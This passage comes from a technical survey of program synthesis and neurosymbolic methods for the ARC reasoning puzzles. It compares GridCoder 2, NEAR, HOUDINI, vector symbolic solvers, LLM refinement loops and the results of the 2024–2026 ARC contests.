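The first and third columns give the clearest comparison because they use the same network. Search raised its score from 10% to 80%. The network's first attempt at a program was about as good as a direct prediction, as it had been in *RobustFill* and on Nye and colleagues' larger grammars. In these experiments, programs therefore help mostly because the system can test them against the examples and try another if they fail. The increase from 43% to 80% is weaker evidence for the effect of running unfinished programs, because the original GridCoder also used a different DSL, with larger and more specialised operations.

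Search with a general language model did badly in the time available. An open-source version of AlphaEvolve, which had GPT-4.1 mini write and revise Python programs, scored 14%. On the recolour-and-shift task, it found the recolouring immediately but never the shift.

GridCoder 2 sometimes found shorter programs than the ones Ouellette had written. For a rotation by 180 degrees, it did the second flip in one instruction where his program took three. Some of its other shortcuts are less reliable. When it shifted a grid to the right, it left out the instructions that turn the leftmost column black, because that column was already black in the puzzle. Ouellette presents this as an efficient solution, but the program would give the wrong answer for a grid with a coloured cell in that column. It passed his test, although it is another example of a program that fits the data without being the intended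 rule.

### A pretrained network catches up

Test-time fine-tuning had done well in the ARC competition, so Ouellette ran a second experiment on the same seven tasks to explain the 10%. He restored the language model's pretrained weights and the augmentations, both of which he had removed from Omni-ARC. The augmentations were flipped or rotated copies of puzzles, which could turn a training task into a test task.

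| Pretrained weights | Augmentations | Test-time fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | All | No | 50% |
| No | All | Yes | 36% |
| No | Restricted | Yes | 10% |

With everything restored, the method scored higher than GridCoder 2.

Some of this gain came from test tasks leaking into the training data. Mirrored copies of "shift right" were examples of the test task "shift left". A less obvious leak came from the training task "shift up, then flip top to bottom", which is the same as flipping first and then shifting down. Rotating those grids gives another test task, "flip left to right, then shift right". On the five remaining tasks, the per-task scores of the full fine-tuning method and GridCoder 2 both average 86%.

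Ouellette concludes that fine-tuning mainly brings out knowledge the language model already had. Shifting the elements of a table, flipping it and replacing some of its values are common exercises in code and mathematics, so Qwen2's pretraining data probably included them. He found no substantial evidence that the method can learn a new kind of task on the spot.

But pretraining on the operations separately isn't the same as pretraining on their combinations. The pretrained model solved none of the "recolour green, shift diagonally" puzzles without test-time fine-tuning and 90% with it. Qwen2 may have already learned this combination, or something close to it, and fine-tuning retrieved it. Or it may have learned the parts and fine-tuning combined them, which would be compositional generalisation with parts that came from pretraining instead of a DSL. GridCoder 2 also starts with its parts,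 since its 34 operations are in its DSL before training begins.

Several tests could separate these readings. The simplest, which Ouellette didn't run, would combine pretrained weights with restricted augmentations. Its score would show how much of the 90% depends on the leaks. Another test would use a language model whose training data is public, so that researchers could search that data for the combinations. In the most decisive test, researchers would invent operations that no existing text describes, teach the model each one separately, and then test it on combinations. If a pretrained model did as well on these as on shifts and flips, its success would be hard to explain as recall. If it fell back towards 10% while GridCoder 2, with the same operations in its language, stayed near 80%, Ouellette's explanation would look right.

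The score of 10% is also a weak basis for judging networks in general. Removing the leaky augmentations was necessary for a clean test, but test-time training on ARC depends heavily on flipped and rotated copies, as Akyürek and colleagues found. Ouellette tried to be fair by giving Omni-ARC 800,000 training pairs of grids, against 200,000 for GridCoder 2, and by trying several fine-tuning settings. Even so, half a billion weights may be too many to train well on 14 kinds of task. Networks better suited to grids, such as VARC, have done far better on real ARC puzzles without pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that one network trained from scratch failed to combine the operations it had practised, while a search over programs succeeded.

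### How many puzzles can the language express?

A predicting network can attempt any puzzle, but GridCoder 2 can solve only those its language can express. To test it on real puzzles, Ouellette added 11 operations and six training tasks. Even then, the language could express at most 18 of the 1,000 training tasks in ARC-AGI-2, mainly because it had no way to pick out objects and move them around. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of the 18, or 1.5% of the whole set. The network without search solved five.

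The original GridCoder had the same problem with a different language. In *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024), Ouellette reported that it solved 23 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks (5.75%). Its language could express only 29 of the 400.

Both systems found solutions to about 80% of the puzzles their operations could solve. A perfect search would have raised their totals only from 15 to 18 and from 23 to 29. Larger gains require more operations, which make the search harder. Ouellette's increase from 34 operations to 45 for ARC-AGI-2 multiplies the number of possible eight-step sequences by about nine.

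## How can a program handle images, noise and other messy data?

Extra operations help only if they have exact inputs. An ARC cell is either green or not, but two photographs of the same dog have different pixel values, so a rule about individual pixels fails when the dog moves or the light changes. Sensor readings also vary, and people mislabel some examples, so there may be no sensible program that fits every example. Researchers therefore look for the program with the best score instead of a perfect fit, and leave perception to neural networks.

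### Searching for the best score

*Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani, 2024) gives a small example in which biologists want a program that marks the video frames where one mouse sniffs another. In one labelled frame the mice are 101 units apart and not sniffing, and in another they are 65 apart and sniffing. The candidate rule is "sniffing if the distance is at most θ", where θ is a number from 0 to 100.

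An ordinary synthesiser stops at the first program that fits. A search for the best score can't stop so easily, because a better program may remain, and θ has infinitely many possible values. Mell and colleagues' method evaluates whole ranges of values at once:

```
θ from 0 to 50         1 frame right
θ from 50 to 100       1 or 2 frames right
    θ from 50 to 75        1 or 2 frames right
    θ from 75 to 100       2 frames right
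```

Any θ from 75 to 100 gets both frames right, so the search can stop without examining the other ranges further. On larger problems, it drops a range once nothing there can beat the best score found so far. The result is the best program for the given examples, but not necessarily for new ones. Thresholds of 80 and 100 both score perfectly here, but they give different results for mice that are 90 units apart.

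### NEAR: networks as temporary stand-ins

Real behaviour needs longer rules than a single threshold. NEAR, a method that Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020) present in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, uses neural networks to estimate how good an unfinished program could become. Its language can process a sequence frame by frame, choose between two branches, and compute weighted sums of measurements such as distance or acceleration. The search works as follows:

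1. It starts with an empty program, which is a single gap.
2. It fills a gap in each way the language allows. One way is "if gap, then gap, else gap", which leaves three smaller gaps.
3. It puts a neural network in each remaining gap and trains the whole program on the labelled examples. This also adjusts the numbers in the code that is already there.
4. It adds the remaining error to a small charge for each operation used so far.
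5. It continues with the partial program that has the lowest total, and stops when the lowest total belongs to a finished program.

A flexible network can imitate any code that might go in the gap, so the error after training should be about as low as the best finished version could reach. Suppose one partial program has an error of 0.20 and a charge of 0.02, and another has an error of 0.35 and a charge of 0.01. The search develops the first. If this produces a finished program with a total of 0.25, the search can ignore the second, whose total is already 0.36.

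Mell and colleagues object that this guarantee holds only if the networks are large enough to imitate any code and training finds their best weights, which is rarely true in practice. If training goes badly, the search may discard a good partial program. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an overly powerful network is also a problem, because it reaches a low error in any gap, so its error no longer distinguishes good partial programs from bad ones.

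The finished program contains no neural networks. The best-known one detects sniffing, and its structure is short:

```
for each frame:
    if the mice are far apart:  score the frame by their accelerations
    otherwise:                  score the frame by their distance
```

According to Shah and colleagues, the program reports a sniff if the mice are close together, or further apart but with similar accelerations. Its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time.

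That program was more accurate than NEAR's average over three runs, which was 0.83 for one version of the search and 0.82 for the other. Accuracy is a poor measure here because sniffing is rare, so a program can score well while missing most of it. The F1 score is more informative, since it is high only if a program finds most of the sniffs and raises few false alarms. Plain enumeration had an accuracy of 0.85, higher than NEAR's, but an F1 score of only 0.22. The better version of NEAR had an F1 score of 0.45 and the recurrent network 0.48. The gap in accuracy between NEAR and the recurrent network was larger for fruit-fly behaviour, where NEAR reached 0.88 and the network 0.96.

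NEAR also had far more than a few examples, since it trained on 12,404 sequences of 100 frames, or more than 1.2 million labelled frames. Tracking software had already turned the video into positions, speeds and distances, so the input was 19 measurements per frame. The result is good evidence that a short program can cope with noisy measurements, but it is little evidence about images or learning from few examples.

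### HOUDINI: a library of trained networks

To work on images directly, a program needs a network that stays in the code. HOUDINI, by Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues (2018), builds a library of such networks, much as DreamCoder builds a library of ordinary functions. One task is to count the images in a list that show a particular digit. In outline, HOUDINI's program is:

```
results = recognise(image) for each image in the list
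return count(results)
```

Both `recognise` and `count` are neural networks. HOUDINI first searches for the program's structure and then trains the networks inside it. After solving a task, it freezes the networks' weights so that later training can't overwrite them, and adds the networks to the library. For a new task, the search can choose a network from the library or a new one to be trained.

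After learning to count digits, HOUDINI reused the counting network to count toys and trained only a new image network. The training labels gave the number of toys in each list of images, but not which images showed them. The new network still learned to recognise the toy, which helped with the next task.

HOUDINI must train each candidate program before evaluating it, so it can try only a few. It narrows the choice using types, which specify the kind of data each function accepts and returns. For example, a function that expects a list of numbers can't receive a single image. For one counting task, there were about 6.5 million ways to combine six components, but only 175 had matching types.

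The hardest task used a grid of photographs of speed-limit signs, where passing a sign with a lower limit added a larger penalty. The program had to compute the route with the lowest total penalty from one corner to every cell. HOUDINI found a program that reads each sign with one network and then applies a second network ten times, updating each cell's total from those of its neighbours. This program has the same structure as the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. HOUDINI's language made the program easier to find because it had a built-in operation for combining a cell with its neighbours.

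Reuse didn't always help. On a version with handwritten digits instead of signs, HOUDINI's typical error in the route cost was 1.50, against 6.49 for a network trained from scratch and 1.76 for one that started with the previous task's weights. But when the task then changed from digits to signs, starting with the previous weights gave a lower error (2.08) than HOUDINI (3.31).

### Objects as vectors

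In HOUDINI, the code and the networks are separate parts. A vector symbolic algebra combines them more closely by representing each symbol as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and processing symbols with fixed arithmetic. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025) applied this to ARC in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, using vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Their solver represents an object's colour, centre and shape as vectors. Binding two position vectors produces the vector for the sum of the two positions. To move an object one cell to the right, the solver binds its centre with the vector for "one to the right". Similar shapes have similar vectors, so the solver can measure how alike two objects are, whereas ordinary symbols are either equal or different.

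The solver tries up to six definitions of an object, such as "connected cells of one colour". It pairs each output object with the most similar input object and looks for the smallest set of actions that explains all the pairs. Where an action applies to only some objects, it trains a one-layer network to identify which ones. In one puzzle, the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue. The network can learn which stripes change colour from only a handful of them because the vectors already describe their geometry.

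A second solver, which Joffe and Eliasmith (2026) describe in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, uses vectors to represent programs instead of objects. It was 235 times more efficient than brute-force search. Joffe (2026), in *Abstract Reasoning with Vector Symbolic Algebras*, also combined the two. These are the scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks:

| Solver | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
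|---|---|---|
| Objects as vectors (2025) | 10.8% | 3.0% |
| Programs as vectors (2026) | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Both combined | 21.0% | 6.3% |

These scores are low even for systems without pretraining, since CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation tasks. The 2025 solver scored zero on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. The two solvers succeeded on almost entirely different ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, since their combined score is almost the sum of their separate scores. They overlapped more on the training tasks, where the combined score is about three points below the sum.

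The 2025 solver found programs that reproduced all the demonstrations in 33.5% of the evaluation tasks but solved only 3.0% of the tasks, so most programs that fitted the demonstrations were wrong. One likely reason is that its language includes an operation that can create any object anywhere, which makes it easy to reproduce a demonstration without capturing the rule.

Measuring similarity by degree can also cause mistakes. In a simpler set of puzzles, the rule is to move every object of a certain colour or shape by one cell. The solver got 100% of the colour puzzles and 89% of the shape puzzles right. When the rule was to move O shapes, it sometimes also moved U shapes, because their vectors are similar.

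### When the network misreads an example

Errors by a neural network inside a program can also cause a synthesiser to reject the right program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes a user who wants to crop photographs to show each person holding a baseball bat. The right program finds people next to bats and crops around them. The user demonstrates this on a photograph of three such people, but the object detector misses one of the bats. The right program then produces two crops instead of three, so an ordinary synthesiser rejects it. The synthesiser may return a wrong program that happens to fit the demonstration, or no program at all.

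The paper's tool, SmartLabel, allows for such errors with a technique called conformal prediction. The network gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the technique uses earlier labelled data to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer with high probability.

Suppose a user wants to count the digits above five in a handwritten ledger. The network reads the four digits as 3, 0 or 8, 6 or 9, and 7, so the right program could return two or three. Because the user says the answer is two, SmartLabel keeps this program. It also keeps some wrong ones, such as "count the digits below four", which would return two if the second digit is 0.

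SmartLabel then asks questions to narrow down the candidates. It can ask for the correct output on another input, or ask what the network should have recognised, such as whether the second digit is a zero or an eight. It picks the question that would rule out the most programs in the worst case, and stops when all the remaining programs are equivalent.

The researchers tested this on 112 tasks in image editing, image search and arithmetic with photographed digits. Each task started with two examples and about 1,500 candidate programs on average. The networks made at least one mistake on 30% of the inputs, and on more than half of the photographs in the editing and search tasks.

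| Method | Found the intended program |
|---|---|
| SmartLabel | 98% |
| SampleSy, which trusts the network | 65% |
| LearnSy, which trusts the network | 58% |

SmartLabel needed 4.9 questions on average, while choosing questions at random took 94. Another version chose questions using the network's confidence and needed 7.9, partly because the network sometimes assigned high confidence to wrong answers. SmartLabel failed in nine of 560 runs, two because they ran out of time and seven because the right answer was missing from one of the sets.

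These results are impressive for so few examples, but the users were simulated and always answered correctly. Even the right program will leave out people in new photographs if the object detector misses their bats.

### Letting pretrained models supply the symbols

A better perception network would reduce these errors, but training one inside a program is difficult. Suppose each example is two pictures of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. If zeros and ones always appear together, the network can swap the two and still get every sum right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls such errors reasoning shortcuts, and explains that many tasks don't contain enough information to teach the right concepts.

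In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue that large pretrained models should handle perception instead. The model receives a prompt to list the relevant symbols, such as the digits in a picture, and an ordinary program processes them. This needs no task-specific training.

One study compared using pretrained models with training networks inside a program on five tasks. The pretrained models did better at working out family relationships from a text (by 39 points) and answering questions about simple scenes (by 15). The trained networks did better at adding digits (by 11 points), evaluating handwritten arithmetic (by 25) and naming plants from their leaves (by 31).

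Stein and colleagues argue that some of these wins came from memorising quirks of the data. When they added a little noise to the handwritten arithmetic, the trained network's accuracy fell by 21 points and the pretrained model's by 6. They also asked people to check the trained network's descriptions of leaves from plants that it had named correctly but the pretrained model hadn't. People rejected about 60% of the descriptions of leaf shape. The network had apparently learned whichever description led the program to the right name.

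This is a good argument for pretrained models if other programs will use the same symbols, but it is less persuasive if someone only wants the name of the plant. The gap narrowed as the pretrained models got larger, and the models in the study, including GPT-4o, are now old. Stein and colleagues accept that small trained networks still make sense where computing power is limited, and that specialised fields with little pretraining data may need fine-tuning.

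If pretrained models can recognise most things, we still have to decide which symbols matter for a task and which program should use them. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its system gets 12 or 20 images, half of which follow a hidden rule. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, proposes relevant objects, properties and actions. A search then combines these into programs using operations such as "and", "not" and counting, and picks the most accurate program.

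In one example, the rule was that an image contains both candles and a birthday cake. When asked directly, a model proposed "contains candle or candles", which was also true of an image that broke the rule. The search can catch such mistakes by running each candidate rule on all the images. For one small model, the method raised average accuracy across five datasets from 57.4% to 70.9%, the largest gain among the models tested. Guessing would give 50%. The search can only use symbols that the model has proposed, so it can't make up for one the model missed.

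Pretrained models can also make the program unnecessary. In *Preliminary Use of Vision Language Model Driven Extraction of Mouse Behavior*, Goulart, Shuler and colleagues (2025) classified mouse behaviour directly from video by giving a vision-language model instructions and labelled examples. They report strong F1 scores for every behaviour, including rare ones such as freezing, without fine-tuning the model. A biologist who only needs the labels may not need a rule like NEAR's, although the labels don't explain what distinguishes one behaviour from another.

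### What a reader loses

When a program contains a neural network, a person can still read how the parts fit together, but not what the network does. In HOUDINI's route-finding program, for example, the code shows that each cell is updated from its neighbours ten times. Whether each update is correct depends on thousands of weights, so testing is the only practical way to check it.

A name can also give readers false confidence. A reader who sees `leaf_shape` in a program will assume it describes the leaf's shape, but Stein and colleagues' human check suggests that it may not. A program with misleading names may be worse than an unlabelled network, because it appears to explain its answer.

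Some benefits of readable code remain. People can inspect the symbols that pass between the network and the program. In one of Stein and colleagues' examples, the program gave the wrong material for a green cylinder, and the list of symbols showed that the model had mistaken metal for rubber. Joffe and Eliasmith can draw what some of their one-layer networks have learned as a picture of a typical shape. Chaudhuri describes a way to prove that some mixed programs are safe without understanding the network. The proof covers any output the network might give. It shows that the surrounding code keeps the result within safe limits, but not how often the network is right.

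Even a program without networks can be harder to read than it looks. NEAR's training needs outputs that change smoothly, so its "if" takes a weighted average of both branches instead of choosing one. The simple description of the sniff program's rule leaves this out, but with the numbers Shah and colleagues published, the "far apart" branch still has 43% of the weight when the distance measurement is zero.

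Shah and colleagues also found that the more accurate programs were harder to read. A very short program for detecting sniffing had an F1 score of only 0.22. It reported sniffing when the intruder mouse was near the right side of the cage and both mice were near the bottom. A longer program scored 0.46, close to the recurrent network's score, but even the researchers found it difficult to interpret. The short program was at least easy to reject, because a mouse's position in the cage is clearly a poor definition of sniffing.

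## What changed when language models began to write the programs?

A synthesiser can solve only the puzzles that its hand-made language can express, and GridCoder's language could express only a small share of the ARC puzzles. A language model can instead write Python, which can express any ARC rule. Because the model was trained on a lot of human code, it gives sensible programs a higher probability than strange ones. One model can therefore replace both the hand-made language and the network that guided the search.

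### Propose, run, revise

Most systems of this kind repeat the same few steps for each puzzle:

1. The language model receives the demonstration pairs and writes a Python function meant to turn each input grid into its output.
2. An interpreter runs the function on the demonstration inputs.
3. If an output is wrong, the model receives its own code, the wrong grid and the correct one, and writes a new version.
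4. Functions that reproduce every demonstration run on the test input. If their answers differ, the system has to choose, often by a vote.

Suppose the model's first attempt at the recolour-and-shift puzzle only recolours. Its top row is 0 3 0, but the demonstration has 0 0 3, and comparing the two makes the missing shift easy to find. A score that only counts correct cells would help much less, because this program gets four of the nine right, while a useless program that returns an all-black grid gets seven.

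Sampling many programs helps even without feedback. If each program is right with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include a right one is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each program has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, a thousand attempts will produce at least one right program 63% of the time, and five thousand will do so 99% of the time. Real attempts do worse because a model tends to repeat the same misinterpretation of a puzzle. More attempts also produce more wrong programs that fit the demonstrations.

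### From sampling to refinement loops

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle, including revisions of programs that had failed. He kept the programs that reproduced the demonstrations. His post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* reports a score of 50%, whereas GPT-4o solved only 9% of the public evaluation tasks by answering directly. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the gain came from the prompts, the thousands of attempts and the checks against the demonstrations.

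Jeremy Berman used fewer attempts and chose more carefully which ones to build on. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes his evolutionary method, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a generation of functions, the software ranks them by their results on the demonstrations, and the best go into the prompts for the next generation. With up to 500 functions per puzzle, the method scored 53.6%, then a record for systems with internet access. The rules allowed $10,000 for 500 puzzles, or $20 each.

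SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, also trains the language model. It alternates between an evolutionary search for programs and fine-tuning the model on the programs the search produces, including the failures. Like TransCoder, it turns failed programs into new practice puzzles. ARC Prize, which gave SOAR second place in its 2025 paper awards, reports that SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 with open models and without a hand-made DSL or a collection of human solutions.

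Writing programs for ARC-AGI-2 was much harder. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of experiments, including an attempt to extend SOAR. The final score was 1.67% on a hidden set, or two of 120 tasks.

In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman responded to the harder puzzles by replacing Python with instructions in English. A rule such as "continue the pattern behind the obstacle" takes one sentence in English but a lot of code. A language model carries out the instructions on each demonstration, and the system can still compare the results with the correct grids. But unlike a Python interpreter, the model can make mistakes while following a correct rule. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on evolutionary search for ARC, reports that this version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at about $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.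 Berman had also switched to a newer model, Grok-4, so it is unclear from the scores how much the change to English contributed.

Eric Pang's 2025 system kept Python and added a growing library, an idea borrowed from DreamCoder. It stores promising programs from earlier puzzles, tries them on the demonstrations of each new puzzle, and includes the best in the prompt. Unlike DreamCoder, it stores whole programs instead of extracting the code they share. It scored about 26% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Berman's result, for roughly an eighth of the price. Reusing old programs seems to have greatly reduced repeated work.

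The company Poetiq improved a strong model's results by putting it in a loop. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's system has the model write code for each task, runs and checks the code, fixes any errors, and combines several independent runs. This raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task from about $0.81 to about $31. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the system later reached 75% on the public tasks for less than $8 per task. The better base model thus gave a higher score at a lower cost, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

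ARC Prize (2025) called these methods, which repeatedly propose, test and revise a solution to one task, refinement loops. Its review of the 2025 contest claims that "refinement is intelligence". The Trelis result is a reason to doubt this, because a loop can only improve a proposal that is already roughly correct.

### Unfamiliar tasks and languages

Python is the most favourable case for language models because their training data contains so much of it. In *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?* (2024), Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis tested models more widely, on list processing, text editing and a graphics language that is rare in pretraining data. Pretrained models did poorly at inferring programs from examples, despite having trained on lots of code. Fine-tuning on generated problems helped a great deal, but mainly when the test problems resembled the generated ones.

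Newer models do far better, at least in a language with published examples. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a study of people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. The researchers needed correct programs in a DSL made for ARC, and they already had 400 human-written solutions for the training tasks. For each evaluation task, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro five of these solutions as examples and asked for five programs. At least one was right for 361 of 392 tasks, or 92%. This figure isn't comparable with a contest score, because the puzzles had been public since 2019 and the researchers could keep whichever program was right. It does show that writing in an unusual language is no longer the main obstacle.

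An experiment with a DSL that didn't exist when the model trained would be more convincing. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *The Price of an Explanation*. They built a library of 91 grid functions from the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to use it on the 120 public evaluation tasks. With a single program per task, the model scored the equivalent of 41.8 tasks using the library and 45.4 in ordinary Python, so the unfamiliar functions lowered its score only a little. However, the functions are written in Python, which makes this an easier test than Li and Ellis's graphics language.

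### What it costs to insist on a program

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how requiring the same model to write a program changes its score. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each test input with a grid 12 times, and its two most common answers counted as its attempts. In the others, it had to write programs with the 91 functions, and the system ranked these programs by how many demonstrations they reproduced. A task counted as solved only if every test output was right.

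| | Tasks solved out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | 93 |
| Best method that required a program | 68 |
| Only by direct answers | 28 |
| Only by a method that required a program | 7 |

When the researchers also counted attempts in ordinary Python, direct answers alone still solved 21 tasks and programs alone solved nine.

The model found a program that reproduced all the demonstrations for 106 of the 120 tasks, including 27 of the 28 that only direct answers solved. But on at least 38 of the 106, the program it submitted gave a wrong answer to the test. With 16 programs per task, at least one was correct for about 72 tasks, and the ranking chose a correct one for 61 to 64. Better ranking could therefore recover around ten tasks, but on the other failed tasks the model never wrote the intended rule.

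This reverses the results of *RobustFill* and of Nye and colleagues, where a network that searched over programs beat a similar network that predicted answers. One reason may be that Gemini 3.5 Flash writes out its reasoning before it answers. It can work out a rule in words, apply it, and revise it if the resulting grid looks wrong. "Direct" here means only that the model did not have to write executable code, so it may keep much of the advantage of an explicit rule. Another reason, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest, is that people designed the puzzles so that other people would agree on the answer, while many programs fit the demonstrations without matching what people find natural.

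The tasks solved only by direct answers also tended to have larger grids, and 54% of them had more than one test input, compared with 26% of the tasks that both approaches solved. In *RobustFill*, programs had the advantage when several cells had to be filled correctly, but here each extra input seems to have given an overfitted program another chance to fail. The tasks with several inputs may also have been harder in other ways.

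Direct answers had a larger budget, at 16.7 model calls per task against at most 16 for programs. This can't explain the gap, because direct answers scored the equivalent of 63.8 tasks with only one answer per test input, or 1.39 calls per task. Program-writing needed 9.9 calls per task to pass that score, or 5.2 with an evolutionary search. With a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead of direct answers grew to more than 30 tasks at every budget. Both models may have memorised some of the public tasks.

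Because the solutions were programs, the evolutionary search could alter and recombine those the model had already written without calling it again. This raised the score from 41.8 to 51.7 with one starting program and from 49.2 to 58.4 with two. The search typically took seven seconds per task, though some tasks took much longer. The system could also stop early once it had two programs that fitted the demonstrations but gave different test answers, which saved up to 49% of the permitted calls. Stopping at the first program that fitted saved 73% but solved ten fewer tasks.

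### The competition record

The ARC contests run on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, and the kind of method that wins them has changed several times. In 2020, a search program won by solving about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while no deep-learning entry solved more than 1%. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, purely symbolic methods dominated the contests up to 2022, mostly clever enumeration with a limit on program length.

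The record was 33% at the start of the 2024 contest. Neural networks with test-time training then raised it to 55.5%. The ARChitects team reached 53.5% with a language model that wrote output grids as text. The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.03%. Chollet and colleagues put NVARC's computing cost at $0.20 per task.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe NVARC, which searches through possible answers instead of programs. It starts with a language model of about four billion weights, trained on 3.26 million grid puzzles and variants, and trains it again on the demonstrations of each new task. The model then writes answers for 16 rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of the test input. The search follows every sequence of cell colours whose total probability stays above 0.2. The system scores the resulting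 grids by how often they came up and the probability the model gives them in fresh variants, and submits the best two.

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize. Tufa Labs came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works, so it is unclear from the score alone whether its success came from programs or networks.

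Other entries provide better evidence about methods. The table gives their scores on the 120 hidden tasks used for the public leaderboard, which shows results during the contest. A separate private set decides the final ranking.

| System | How it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's released model | Predicts grids after test-time training | 28.96% (average of four runs) |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Adds program search without a network | 31.53% |
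| NVARC trained on more real puzzles | Predicts grids after test-time training | 33.06% (average of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons in words, then writes a program as a check | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reasons, with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |
| Frieder's coding agents | Write, test and revise programs | 87.22% |

Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the same leaderboard. It had about a fiftieth as many weights as NVARC but scored higher.

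Nguyen and Trinh produced four of the six results in the table. To test whether more computer-generated rules would help NVARC, they also built 12,000 programs that behaved differently from one another on a fixed set of test grids. From these they made 95,993 puzzles, each with demonstrations that ruled out the closest competing programs they had found. No model trained on these or other synthetic puzzles beat one trained only on 1,920 real ones. This fits the account in *The Price of an Explanation* that human puzzle designers prefer certain rules, and that training on thousands of logically distinct rules doesn't teach a model which rules designers prefer.

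Nguyen and Trinh used programs differently with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model first reasons in words and gives a grid, then writes a Python function, which the system runs on the demonstrations. If the function fits them all, its output serves as a second answer, and these answers have high precision. Together with better use of the time limit and further training, this raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%. They attribute most of the gain to changes in how the system runs the model. The program checks the first answer and can supply an alternative, so the model doesn't have to express every rule as code.

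### Coding agents on a contest computer

The strongest program-writing system in the table, Frieder's, is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one of the open models that Nguyen and Trinh used. After the agents have written and tested programs for a puzzle, a refiner inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids directly, so the final answer may differ from every program's output.

Contest entries run without internet access on four modest graphics processors and have twelve hours for about 340 test inputs, or roughly two minutes each. The model was too big to run many agents on this hardware, so Frieder devoted much of his work to shrinking it. He removed the parts that contributed least, stored most of the remaining weights in three bits each, and trained the smaller model to imitate the original. A faster second model drafted text for the large one to check. One of the selected entries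 also used weights he had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

Frieder's system scored 30 points more than Nguyen and Trinh's, which used the same base model and a program-checking tool. The systems differ in too many ways to credit the gap to the agents, the refiner or the engineering alone. Frieder draws the same conclusion in his title, *No Silver Bullets*. Still, the comparison shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it, even when both systems can run code.

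### AlexNot without a network

AlexNot, which has no neural network, is at the other extreme in cost. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or 16 puzzles out of 120. Case and Danger report that it costs $0.000035 per task, over 5,000 times less than NVARC, and processes all 240 hidden contest tasks in under five minutes. They describe its score as on par with the top three private scores of 2025. That comparison is generous, since NVARC scored 24.03% on the private tasks and developers can study the public tasks while they build a system.

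AlexNot runs so quickly that nearly all of the twelve hours remain for another solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which they present as evidence that neural and symbolic methods together beat either alone. The likely gain is about 2.6 points, measured against the 28.96% that NVARC's released model averages by itself on the leaderboard tasks, rather than against NVARC's 24.03% in 2025. The scores of identical NVARC runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a gain of this size in a single combined run could be luck. Combining the two is still sensible, because solvers that succeed on different puzzles should solve more together.

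When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran their evolutionary search without a language model, it found no program that fitted the demonstrations of any of the 120 tasks in three full attempts. AlexNot also uses an evolutionary search, but its hand-written pattern-matchers guide it towards promising operations. Program search seems to need a way to generate good candidates, whether hand-written or learned by a network. So far the learned version is much stronger, although it costs far more to train and run.

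### Programs that model a game

In ARC-AGI-3, a program can model a whole game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a system in which a language model identifies the objects on the screen and writes the game's rules as code. The system checks the code's predictions against the moves made so far, revises the code when a prediction fails, and then uses it to plan ahead. Planning inside the program helps the score, which depends on how few moves the player makes, because it uses no moves in the real game.

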